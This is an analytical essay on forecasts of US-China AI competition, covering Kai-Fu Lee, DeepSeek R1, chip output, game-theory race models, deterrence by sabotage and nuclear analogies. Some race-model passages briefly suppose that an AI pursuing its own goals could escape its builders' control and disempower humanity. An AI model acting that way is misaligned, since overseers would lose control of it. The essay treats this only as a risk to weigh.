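The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018) reported that Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invests in AI startups, told a San Francisco conference in September 2018 that China would take the lead in five years. Lee's book *AI Superpowers* predicted only a slight lead after five years, according to China Daily. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* reported that he suggested in a talk about the book that China could pull ahead in business AI in as little as two years. The prediction in the conference speech is the easiest to check, and its deadline was September 2023.

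Lee explained his reasoning in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*. He thought AI had moved from an era of discovery to one of implementation. Many people now knew the algorithms, so success would depend on speed, execution, capital and data, and he believed China had an edge in all of them. Google probably had more users than the Chinese company Tencent, but Tencent knew much more about each user because its app WeChat covered messaging, payments, shopping and transport. Lee accepted that America was at least ten years ahead in fundamental research, but he thought this mattered little because researchers published openly and their work reached Beijing within hours. A slide from his investment firm, Sinovation Ventures (2020), summarized the argument as "Big Market = Big Data = Best AI".

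When the deadline came, GPT-4 was six months old and no Chinese model had passed it, so Lee was wrong about which country would lead in frontier models. He was probably right that research would spread quickly, which helps explain why China has lagged by months and not a decade. His main mistake was to think that the era of discovery was over. The next big advance came from training large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, on general text with enormous amounts of compute, which was not among his four factors. Records of what people buy and where they travel are good for recommending products but much less useful for teaching a model to write code or prove theorems.

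He also expected different companies to matter. In 2018, before DeepSeek existed, he pointed to Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and startups such as Bitmain and Megvii.

Lee has since given a more detailed forecast. In VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*, he expects the United States to lead in research and in selling AI to businesses, and China to lead in consumer applications and robotics. One of his reasons is that Chinese companies are not used to paying for software subscriptions. This forecast is more useful than his earlier one because each part can be tested separately, but it still needs dates.

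The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an American body of technology executives, security officials and academics, was more cautious in 2021. It concluded that China had the resources, talent and ambition to surpass the United States within a decade "if current trends do not change", as quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. That decade ends in 2031, but the trends have arguably changed already. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking, and Washington imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. Supporters can therefore defend the forecast whether or not China leads in 2031, by saying either that the warning was right or that it worked.

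The commission's description of the present is easier to check. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". This was plausible for face recognition but overstated what China could do with language models. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center went further, claiming that China had in many cases already overtaken the United States. An article in the journal China Leadership Monitor argued that analysts who concentrate on innovation overstate China's challenge, citing a report by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt as an example. Schmidt also chaired the NSCAI, so the alarmed forecasts of those years were not fully independent of each other.

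### "Years, not months"

Sceptics made the opposite error of underestimating China. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, June 2023) that fear of China should not stop Washington from regulating AI. They wrote that Chinese LLMs were "years, not months" behind, and Chinese researchers they had spoken with thought the lag was at least two or three years.

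The three researchers gave several reasons to discount impressive announcements. A Chinese model called WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined predictions from a series of models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples when it launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Chinese developers also depended on American chips. The researchers found 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia's chips and only three trained on Chinese ones.

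The authors also expected censorship to hold Chinese companies back. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models were not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules would also have made developers verify the truth of their training material.

The article was right that China was not about to surge ahead. More than three years later, China still hasn't taken the lead. But the article overestimated the lag, giving a range that started at 24 months. A Chinese model passed GPT-4, the best model in the world at the time of writing, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch's data start in 2023, so the lag behind older models may have been longer, but no later lag in its series comes close to two years. The article did allow that Chinese developers "may yet turn a corner".

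They compared China to a cyclist riding in the slipstream of faster competitors and treated this as a weakness. The comparison may support the opposite conclusion, because although slipstreaming is a weakness for anyone who wants to take the lead, it makes staying close behind much easier. Their prediction that Chinese progress would slow if foreign progress did is still untested.

### DeepSeek R1

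In mid-2024, Lee still thought China was waiting for its "ChatGPT moment", according to Liang and Li of DIGITIMES Asia. Many analysts assumed American sanctions were holding Chinese AI back. Metaculus had already recognised a Chinese frontier laboratory in May 2024, so forecasters who followed the models closely had less reason to be surprised by what came next.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first well-known model of this type, o1, about four months earlier but had kept its method secret. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and an account of how it had trained the model. The release showed that a Chinese company could rediscover an important new technique within months, and it gave everyone else a way to do the same.

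The low cost attracted even more attention. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, but many reports treated it as the whole cost of competing with OpenAI. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* describes similar talk of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The institute worried that other countries would choose cheap Chinese open models if America offered no alternative.

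These reactions contained at least four predictions, and they have done very differently since.

Investors who sold Nvidia feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips, but demand rose. The China Finance 40 Forum calculated that American AI spending was on track to reach $840 billion in 2026. Developers used the more efficient methods to train and run more models, and reasoning models also need a lot of compute each time they answer.

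Others concluded that sanctions had failed. R1 was weak evidence for this because DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. The company's founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban, not money. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), written five months after R1, found that export controls were still limiting the compute available to Chinese developers. Zhipu also reportedly faced delays in 2026 because it lacked chips. But the prediction that sanctions would keep China far from the frontier also proved wrong.

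A third reading was that China had almost caught up. In March 2025, Lee told Reuters that he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind in everything, but now put the gap at perhaps three months in some core technologies, and that China was even ahead in areas such as infrastructure software engineering (Kathmandu Post, 2025). Lee runs a Chinese AI company, so he had an interest in the answer. Three months was too optimistic as a prediction for all of AI, because by Epoch's rule the lag was more than eight months at the end of that year. Analysts had assumed that China would catch up on everything as fast as it had on one new technique.

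Later events support the argument in DT Next's *Deepseek moment* that R1 resulted from years of growing research capacity. Some people had dismissed R1 as a fluke, but Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have each produced a leading Chinese model since. In his later talk, Lee said that the ten highest-rated open-weight models were all Chinese.

RAND forecast that China would probably remain "at least a close second". That has held up well so far, although "close" could mean a lag of three months or twelve. RAND's explanation has also held up: private companies drove most of the progress, helped by state support, some of which was wasteful. China's 2017 AI plan gave companies the leading role in choosing technologies, but it also praised the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on large projects. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, so its success fits the idea of company leadership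 much better than that of concentrated state resources.

### How many chips China can make

Forecasts of chip production cover both how advanced a chip Chinese factories can make and how many they can make. The American export controls of October 2022 were meant to stop Chinese factories from making logic chips at the 14-nanometre generation or below (smaller numbers mean newer generations). In August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Anyone who expected the controls to hold Chinese chipmaking at 14 nanometres was wrong within a year. But SMIC made the processor with older machines that foreign companies had sold to China, and a working phone chip does not show that a factory can produce large AI chips cheaply.

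In the best-known official estimate of volume, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its output for 2025. That implies about 300,000 for 2025, so if the report was accurate, Kessler's maximum was about 100,000 too low.

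Each 910C chip contains two large pieces of silicon called dies, so a count of dies is twice the count of finished chips. Huawei had also obtained a stock of dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through an intermediary. Kessler could therefore have been right about what Chinese factories could make and still have underestimated how many chips Huawei could deliver. To be compared with the outcome, a forecast would have to specify whether it counts finished chips or dies, and whether it includes imported ones. The figure for 2026 was a plan, so it is not evidence that Huawei made that many.

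Even by the higher figures, China did not have enough chips. Chinese companies would have had much less reason to smuggle in so many Nvidia chips if Huawei could have met their needs.

Lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon, limits how advanced a chip Chinese factories can make. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and ASML is barred from exporting them to China. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in December 2024 that the ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. A year later, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

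The prototype arrived earlier than many people had expected, but it does not refute Fouquet's forecast. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype to machines that made chips commercially. But one company's history is a weak basis for a forecast, and China has the advantage of knowing that the method works and can hire people who have done it before. Commercial production before about 2032 would show that Fouquet was too pessimistic about China, but working test chips in 2028 would not.

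### Forecasts still open

Bloomberg Intelligence published the most ambitious recent projection in October 2026. It expects China to lead eight of 17 strategic technologies by 2030, including large language models. The fullest press account is Al Bayan's *«بلومبرغ إنتليجنس»: الصين مرشحة لقيادة نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي بحلول 2030*, in Arabic. Bloomberg Intelligence also expects China to lead in biopharmaceutical manufacturing and three categories of new energy, among them electric vehicles and energy storage. The analysts say that China is already ahead in humanoid robots and parts of shipbuilding. If both are among the 17, they bring the number of named leads to seven, and the forecast for these two is mainly that China will keep its lead.

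The language model forecast is much bolder, but also confusing. The same analysts expect American models to keep a slight edge at the frontier, while China has the advantage in using AI cheaply. Adevărul's *SUA și China se apropie de paritate în domeniul inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian account, quotes their conclusion that the two countries will share leadership. Under that forecast, China can "lead" in language models only if leadership means something other than having the best model, such as having the most users, the lowest price or the most downloads. According to Li, China already ranked first in downloads of open models in 2025, so on that measure the prediction would have come true before Bloomberg Intelligence made it.

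Other scorecards show how much the result depends on the definition of leading. In 2024, Bloomberg's researchers judged that China led five of the 13 technologies (38%) in a 2015 government plan and was catching up in seven, according to Semafor's *US struggles to stop China tech dominance*. DT Next cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's finding that China leads in 57 of 64 technologies (89%). That institute counts highly cited research papers, which are an early sign of capability but do not show who can make or sell the product. Bloomberg Intelligence's projection of 47% for 2030 is much closer to the 38% figure.

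The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) was more sceptical, judging that China was unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030. It based this on funding, regulation, talent, the spread of AI through the economy, model performance and compute.

Gartner, a market research firm, predicts that the share of companies worldwide using Chinese models will rise from 5% in 2025 to 50% by 2027, according to Global Times' *China’s AI models narrowing performance gap, highlighted by cost efficiency*. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

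| Forecast | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China leads eight of 17 technologies by 2030 (Bloomberg Intelligence) | China ranks first in at least eight, by measures chosen before 2030 | It ranks first in seven or fewer |
| American models keep a slight frontier edge in 2030 (Bloomberg Intelligence) | A lag of a few months on private tests | Chinese models in front, or more than a year behind |
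| China narrows the chip gap by 2030 without becoming self-sufficient (Bloomberg Intelligence) | Better Chinese chips, with continued dependence on foreign chips or tools | No narrowing, or leading models that need no foreign chips or tools |
| China does not sustainably surpass the United States by 2030 (Recorded Future) | America still ahead in most of the six areas | China ahead in most of them for several years |
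| Core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan in 2030 (2017 plan) | A total above that without related industries | A lower total on the same definition |
| Half of companies use Chinese models by 2027 (Gartner) | A survey that repeats the 2025 method and finds at least 50% | The same survey finds clearly less |
| Over 70% penetration in China by 2027 (State Council) | A published count of eligible users or firms, with over 70% using the products | A lower share in that count |

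Gartner's prediction is the easiest to check early. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 5% to 50% would put adoption at about 16% in 2026. If the figure is much lower, most of the increase would have to come in a single year. But a company could count as an adopter because one team tried a free model, so surveys should also measure how much of the company's AI work runs on Chinese models.

The Chinese adoption target has a similar problem. A phone with an AI assistant might count towards it even if the owner never uses the assistant. The 30% figure for manufacturers can't serve as a baseline because it counts firms, while the target concerns devices and agents. If officials announce in 2027 that they have passed 70%, the significance of that figure will depend on the denominator they used.

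## Predicting how rival governments respond to each other

Even if an analyst knows that China is about seven months behind, either government could respond in several ways. Washington could use its lead to make models safer, or race harder because China is close. Beijing could settle for second place, copy faster or try to stop the American projects. Many forecasts of these choices come from game theory, which treats each government as a player that picks whatever serves it best, given what it expects its rival to do. The analyst assigns each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a government values it. Nobody can observe these numbers, yet a small change in one can reverse the forecast.

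### One disputed number

Suppose two states must each choose between racing towards very powerful AI and holding back. The table shows what one state gets, in invented units.

| Its choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if winning alone risks losing control of the AI | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone gives a state a payoff of 4, it does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races too (1 against 0). Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talks would not change the forecast unless they changed the payoffs.

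If the danger of losing control cuts the payoff for racing alone to 2, a government's better choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better whenever p is above 50%. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both hold back. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

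The forecast reverses when the value of racing alone crosses 3. Suppose a safe victory is worth 4 and losing control is worth −6. Racing alone is then worth 2 on average if the chance of losing control is 20%, which is below the threshold, and 3.5 if the chance is 5%, which is above it. Two analysts who disagreed only about whether the risk was 20% or 5% would therefore make opposite forecasts. To be right, they would also have to know how large the leaders believe the risk is.

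### Why information can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

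A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to a maximum µ, which sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which makes little difference if µ is 10.

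Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first row shows, surprisingly, that disaster is more likely when teams know more. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team's lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety level is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know the capabilities can't tell when a rival is close behind, so they have less reason to reduce safety.

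But the last row shows that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to take risks when they learn they are close. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises the research more favourably, saying that revealing capabilities reduces risk except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. So an analyst can't predict whether an American-Chinese transparency agreement would make AI safer without estimating how decisive a small lead would be.

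### When a pause serves both sides

Armstrong and colleagues gave a disaster a value of 0, the same as defeat by a rival at maximum enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be far worse than any defeat. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything that matters economically. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. The key variable is the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning safely, so a value of 1 means they are equally large.

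For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges:

- Below a cost of about 0.76, both states race.
- From 0.76 to about 2.2, each pauses only if it expects the other to do so.
- Above 2.2, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the states are more certain about what it takes to build superintelligence, the two boundaries rise to about 1.6 and 8.9, so the states would have to be much more afraid before they would pause.

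Unequal states behave differently from equal ones. Suppose the cost is 1 and the leader would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice. Under the same formulas, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The same fear of disaster that gives equal rivals a chance to cooperate would produce a one-sided race here. Applied to 2026, the model could predict that a cautious America pauses while China tries to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper published by GovAI, comes closer to predicting the opposite. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up first.

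Roussel and colleagues show that racing is not inevitable, but there are three reasons to be cautious about their further claim that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. First, a state that "pauses" in their formulas can still win the race, so their pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. Second, they took the 15% risk from surveys of AI researchers, and governments may estimate it differently. Third, their evidence that fear is growing consists of open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and a declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023. These show concern, but not how much power a president would give up. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

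Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paired 338 people as rival companies. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps per round, compared with 1 for safe development, and paid more immediately. But it also raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

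The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. The players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices either. The opponent's last move mattered most. In a level race, a player who had just chosen safely had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed. Online volunteers are poor stand-ins for governments, but the result gives some support to forecasts based on how rivals react to each other rather than on how cautious each is by nature.

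### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, using methods that could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the threat of sabotage works, no state will make the attempt. The main forecast is therefore hard to check, because deterrence would look the same from outside as a lack of interest in domination.

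Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 from dominance and lose 5 if a rival sabotaged its attempt. The attempt is worth making unless the chance of successful sabotage is above two thirds. If the rival has an 80% chance of noticing in time, an 80% chance of then daring to act and an 80% chance of succeeding, sabotage works only 51% of the time, and deterrence fails. But if the government would lose 20 from a failed attempt, perhaps because it could lead to war, deterrence holds, because the chance of sabotage now only has to be above one third.

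One of the main objections to this chain is that the rival may not notice in time. AI laboratories often keep their best models internal, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another game model of AI development, assumes that rivals can observe new capabilities only after a delay. Defenders of deterrence can reply that big training runs need big data centres, which satellites can see, and large staffs, which spies can recruit from. States can also get deep into each other's computers. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that went undetected in American infrastructure for years. However, satellite images of a data centre don't show what the model inside can do.

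Critics also ask what should trigger an attack. AI improves in small steps, and a state could keep going as long as no single step seemed worth a war. Governments could name a trigger in advance, such as AI that improves itself without human researchers, but AI already does some of the research, so two governments could easily disagree about whether a rival had reached the threshold.

Sabotage could escalate into war. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage want states to agree on a ladder of limited responses and to build data centres away from cities. This would make an attack less dangerous, and perhaps therefore a more credible threat. However, the safest methods may also be the least effective. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a rival's programme, and a laboratory with good backups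 might lose only weeks. Missiles would do more damage, but both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. The threat of sabotage could plausibly make a reckless project more expensive, but a forecast that it will deter everyone from starting one is much less certain.

### Preventive attack

A preventive attack is one that a state launches because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's total dominance at 100 and the harm from attacking at 20, and thinks an attack has a 50% chance of working. It should attack only if it believes the rival has more than a 40% chance of achieving dominance. A forecast of whether it will attack therefore depends mostly on its estimate of that chance, which could change within weeks.

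Writers have cited RAND researcher Zachary Burdette's work both to warn of preventive attack and to question how likely it is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites Burdette and colleagues to warn that adversaries might be tempted to fight before the United States acquires AI that could give it lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash to argue that it is hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. The two views are compatible if leaders currently consider superintelligence unlikely but might later change their minds.

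Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until there is concrete evidence, which reduces the risk of an attack for now. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. In the wargames described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), states that were behind frequently started a conflict near the end of the game. A dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into war partly because of AI, even if neither side decided to attack the other's laboratories.

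### What nuclear history can predict

Many of these arguments borrow from the history of nuclear weapons. To forecast by analogy, an analyst finds a similar case, checks whether its causes are present again and predicts a similar result. But nuclear history supports several different forecasts. The superpowers raced, but they also signed treaties. Plans in the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control failed. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to stop an unfavourable change in the balance of power.

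The record on preventive attack is mixed too. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet or Chinese programmes before they produced a bomb. China and America both have nuclear weapons, so these cases suggest that either is unlikely to openly attack the other's AI projects. Covert sabotage seems more likely. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, although Iran's programme recovered.

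AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect the forecast. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two rivals might both think they are ahead. Even with missiles, Americans in the late 1950s feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Private companies build the leading AI models, and a thief can copy one much more easily than a warhead. If AI could also pursue goals of its own, which a nuclear weapon can't, the winner of the race might lose control of the AI. The Cold War had no close parallel to that risk.

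Rendall and colleagues also question whether a nuclear-style race is happening. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the early nuclear age, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. They write that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that most claims to the contrary come from American sources. They infer this largely from public behaviour, so a secret Chinese project could prove them wrong. Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one by Roussel and colleagues, so the doubts about racing that the two papers share are not fully independent. If they are right, a model that assumes two determined racers begins with a false assumption.

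### The claim that fast progress makes forecasting easier

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that geopolitics would become easier to forecast if AI advanced very fast. It accepts that geopolitics is ordinarily hard to predict because economies, alliances, leaders and armies all matter, but argues that these factors would hardly count compared with access to the best AI.

The argument starts from the point when AI has automated most of the difficult work in AI research. The best AI would then also produce the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage would keep growing. At some point, it would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat everyone else. Governments that foresaw this would pour money into the race and protect their projects like military secrets. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that no international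 agreement stops them, and describes these branches:

| What happens | Superpowers | Middle powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader finishes first and keeps control | It dominates all other countries. | They depend entirely on the winner's goodwill, even if they were its allies. |
| The leader loses control of its AI | Humanity dies out or permanently loses power. | They suffer the same fate. |
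| The laggard sees that it is losing | It attacks, and a major war follows. | They have little power to prevent it. |
| Progress stalls before AI automates research | No single factor decides the outcome. | They may lose influence as foreign companies automate their economies. |

A middle power is a state with real influence but no frontier AI industry like the American or Chinese one. In scenarios where AI advances quickly, such a state could join a superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the authors call the "Vassal's Wager". This succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a terrible war. Even then, the middle power could do nothing if the superpower later violated its sovereignty.

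The general point is sound, because an analyst can ignore many details if one factor overwhelms the rest, much as a spectator can predict that a chess computer will beat a beginner without predicting its moves. Drexler, who is sceptical about racing, agrees that some long-term effects of advanced AI are easier to predict than next year's developments. The argument also connects a technical event, the automation of research, to a change in how states behave, which most game models do not do.

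The summary assigns no probabilities to domination by one country, human extinction or a war between superpowers, so knowing which factor matters is not enough to predict which of these very different outcomes will happen. Much depends on whether the lagging country can see what the leader is doing. This visibility is supposed to keep the peace under deterrence by sabotage, but in this forecast it triggers the war. The two forecasts differ on whether the leader would stop once it knew that its rival was watching.

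The claim that the leader's advantage can only grow is also open to doubt. Suppose automated research lets the leader make three years of ordinary progress every year, while the follower makes two. The gap then grows by one year annually. If the follower can copy another year's worth of progress each year through distillation, spying or hiring, the gap stops growing. Chinese laboratories have stayed roughly seven months behind despite having far less compute, so copying has probably offset a large disadvantage. But people still did most of the research during that period, so the record doesn't refute the claim. A leader that kept its best models secret could also make copying much harder.

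Drexler expects automated research to make progress less predictable, because cheap experiments would encourage researchers to try more unfamiliar designs. He also expects governments to remain unsure what their rivals have built or stolen. He concludes that no country can be confident of winning and that this uncertainty is a reason to cooperate. In the single-factor argument, the race itself is the predictable part. Both views could be right about the technology and still differ on the politics, since a frightened government might respond to uncertainty with either talks or more spending.

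Nuclear weapons are perhaps the hardest test of the single-factor premise, because AI access would not determine everything if a country without advanced AI could still destroy the leader's cities. Rendall and colleagues describe a dispute over whether such a country could. Some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles or build a nearly perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Advice from Forethought, a research organisation, makes sense only if AI is not yet the single factor that matters. It recommends that middle powers keep the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons and build factories, robots and chips, which would give them bargaining power.

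Many experts also reject the premise of very fast progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. One expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate, another expects humanity to lose control, and the third expects AI to replace a lot of human work without overturning the international order. The single-factor forecast draws on the first two. If the third group is right, the branch of the forecast that applies is the one where progress stalls. The forecast models that branch in less detail, and its authors say it is harder to predict.

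Finally, treating each superpower as one player ignores disagreements within it. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht argues that these disagreements are largely why the superpowers have not said clearly what winning would mean. A country whose officials want different things may do something that no single set of payoffs would predict.

### The American-Chinese AI dialogue

Real diplomacy offered a partial test in 2026. On 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

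The announcement fits the version of the two-state game in which trust matters. If both governments fear losing control, talking could raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. The announcement also fits the prisoner's dilemma, because both sides can talk with little sacrifice and without slowing down. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage could also welcome the incident channel, since it might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The announcement doesn't contradict the single-factor argument either, because that argument applies only if no agreement can prevent dangerous AI development, and a dialogue alone does not prevent it.

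So the announcement should change an analyst's views only a little. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma are equally likely, and that such a dialogue had a 70% chance of happening under the first and 50% under the second. After the announcement, the probability of the trust game should rise from 50% to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%. A verified limit on training would be much stronger evidence. If it had a 15% chance of happening under the trust game and 2% under the prisoner's dilemma, it would raise the probability of the trust game from 50% to about 88%.

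Competition continued after the talks, and by late November Washington had tightened its chip-rental rules. This is some evidence that the talks had not quickly built trust, but it doesn't show that they had failed, because the Cold War superpowers also negotiated over nuclear weapons while building more of them. Another meeting would add little evidence either way. It would be more informative if a government delayed one of its own models because of a warning received through the incident channel, or let foreign inspectors into a data centre, since either would put that government at a disadvantage if the other side kept racing.

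## Predicting how other countries and domestic politics adapt

In most game-theory models of an AI race, the country that finishes first wins the prize. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained on their rivals in the past by spreading a new technology through the whole economy, even if it was invented elsewhere. If he is right and AI follows the same pattern, the seven-month lag between Chinese and American models is a poor guide to which economy will gain more from AI, and a country with no frontier laboratory could still do well.

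### Inventing first or spreading furthest

Ding's diffusion theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which have so many uses that they change most of an economy, as electricity did. To spread one, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to their own factory or office, so Ding gives more weight to how widely a country trains people than to its star scientists. He is arguing against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating invention in the fastest-growing industries of its day.

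*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's evidence from three industrial revolutions. In the first, British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so factory machinery spread quickly. In the second, Germany excelled in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools across many industries and pulled ahead in productivity.

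Japan in the 1980s is the most useful case because the two theories predict different outcomes. Japanese companies led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, so by leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it never did. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* gives Ding's explanation that America had a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists who brought computers into ordinary workplaces. Ding also tested the link between software training and computerisation in a larger group of countries, so the evidence for the theory extends beyond three case studies.

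David Kang, one of the reviewers, offers a simpler explanation for Japan, that it had too few people. He gives Japan 130 million people and the United States 350 million, so to match American output each Japanese person would have had to produce nearly three times as much as each American. His American figure is much too high for the 1990s, but even at Ding's ratio of about one half, Japan would have needed twice the American output per head. Ding replies that the challenge was real, because Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%. These two figures can't use the same prices, since half the population at 85% per head gives a total of only about 43%. The 71% figure probably reflects a strong yen. Kang's objection therefore still holds, and Japan is weaker evidence for diffusion than it first appears.

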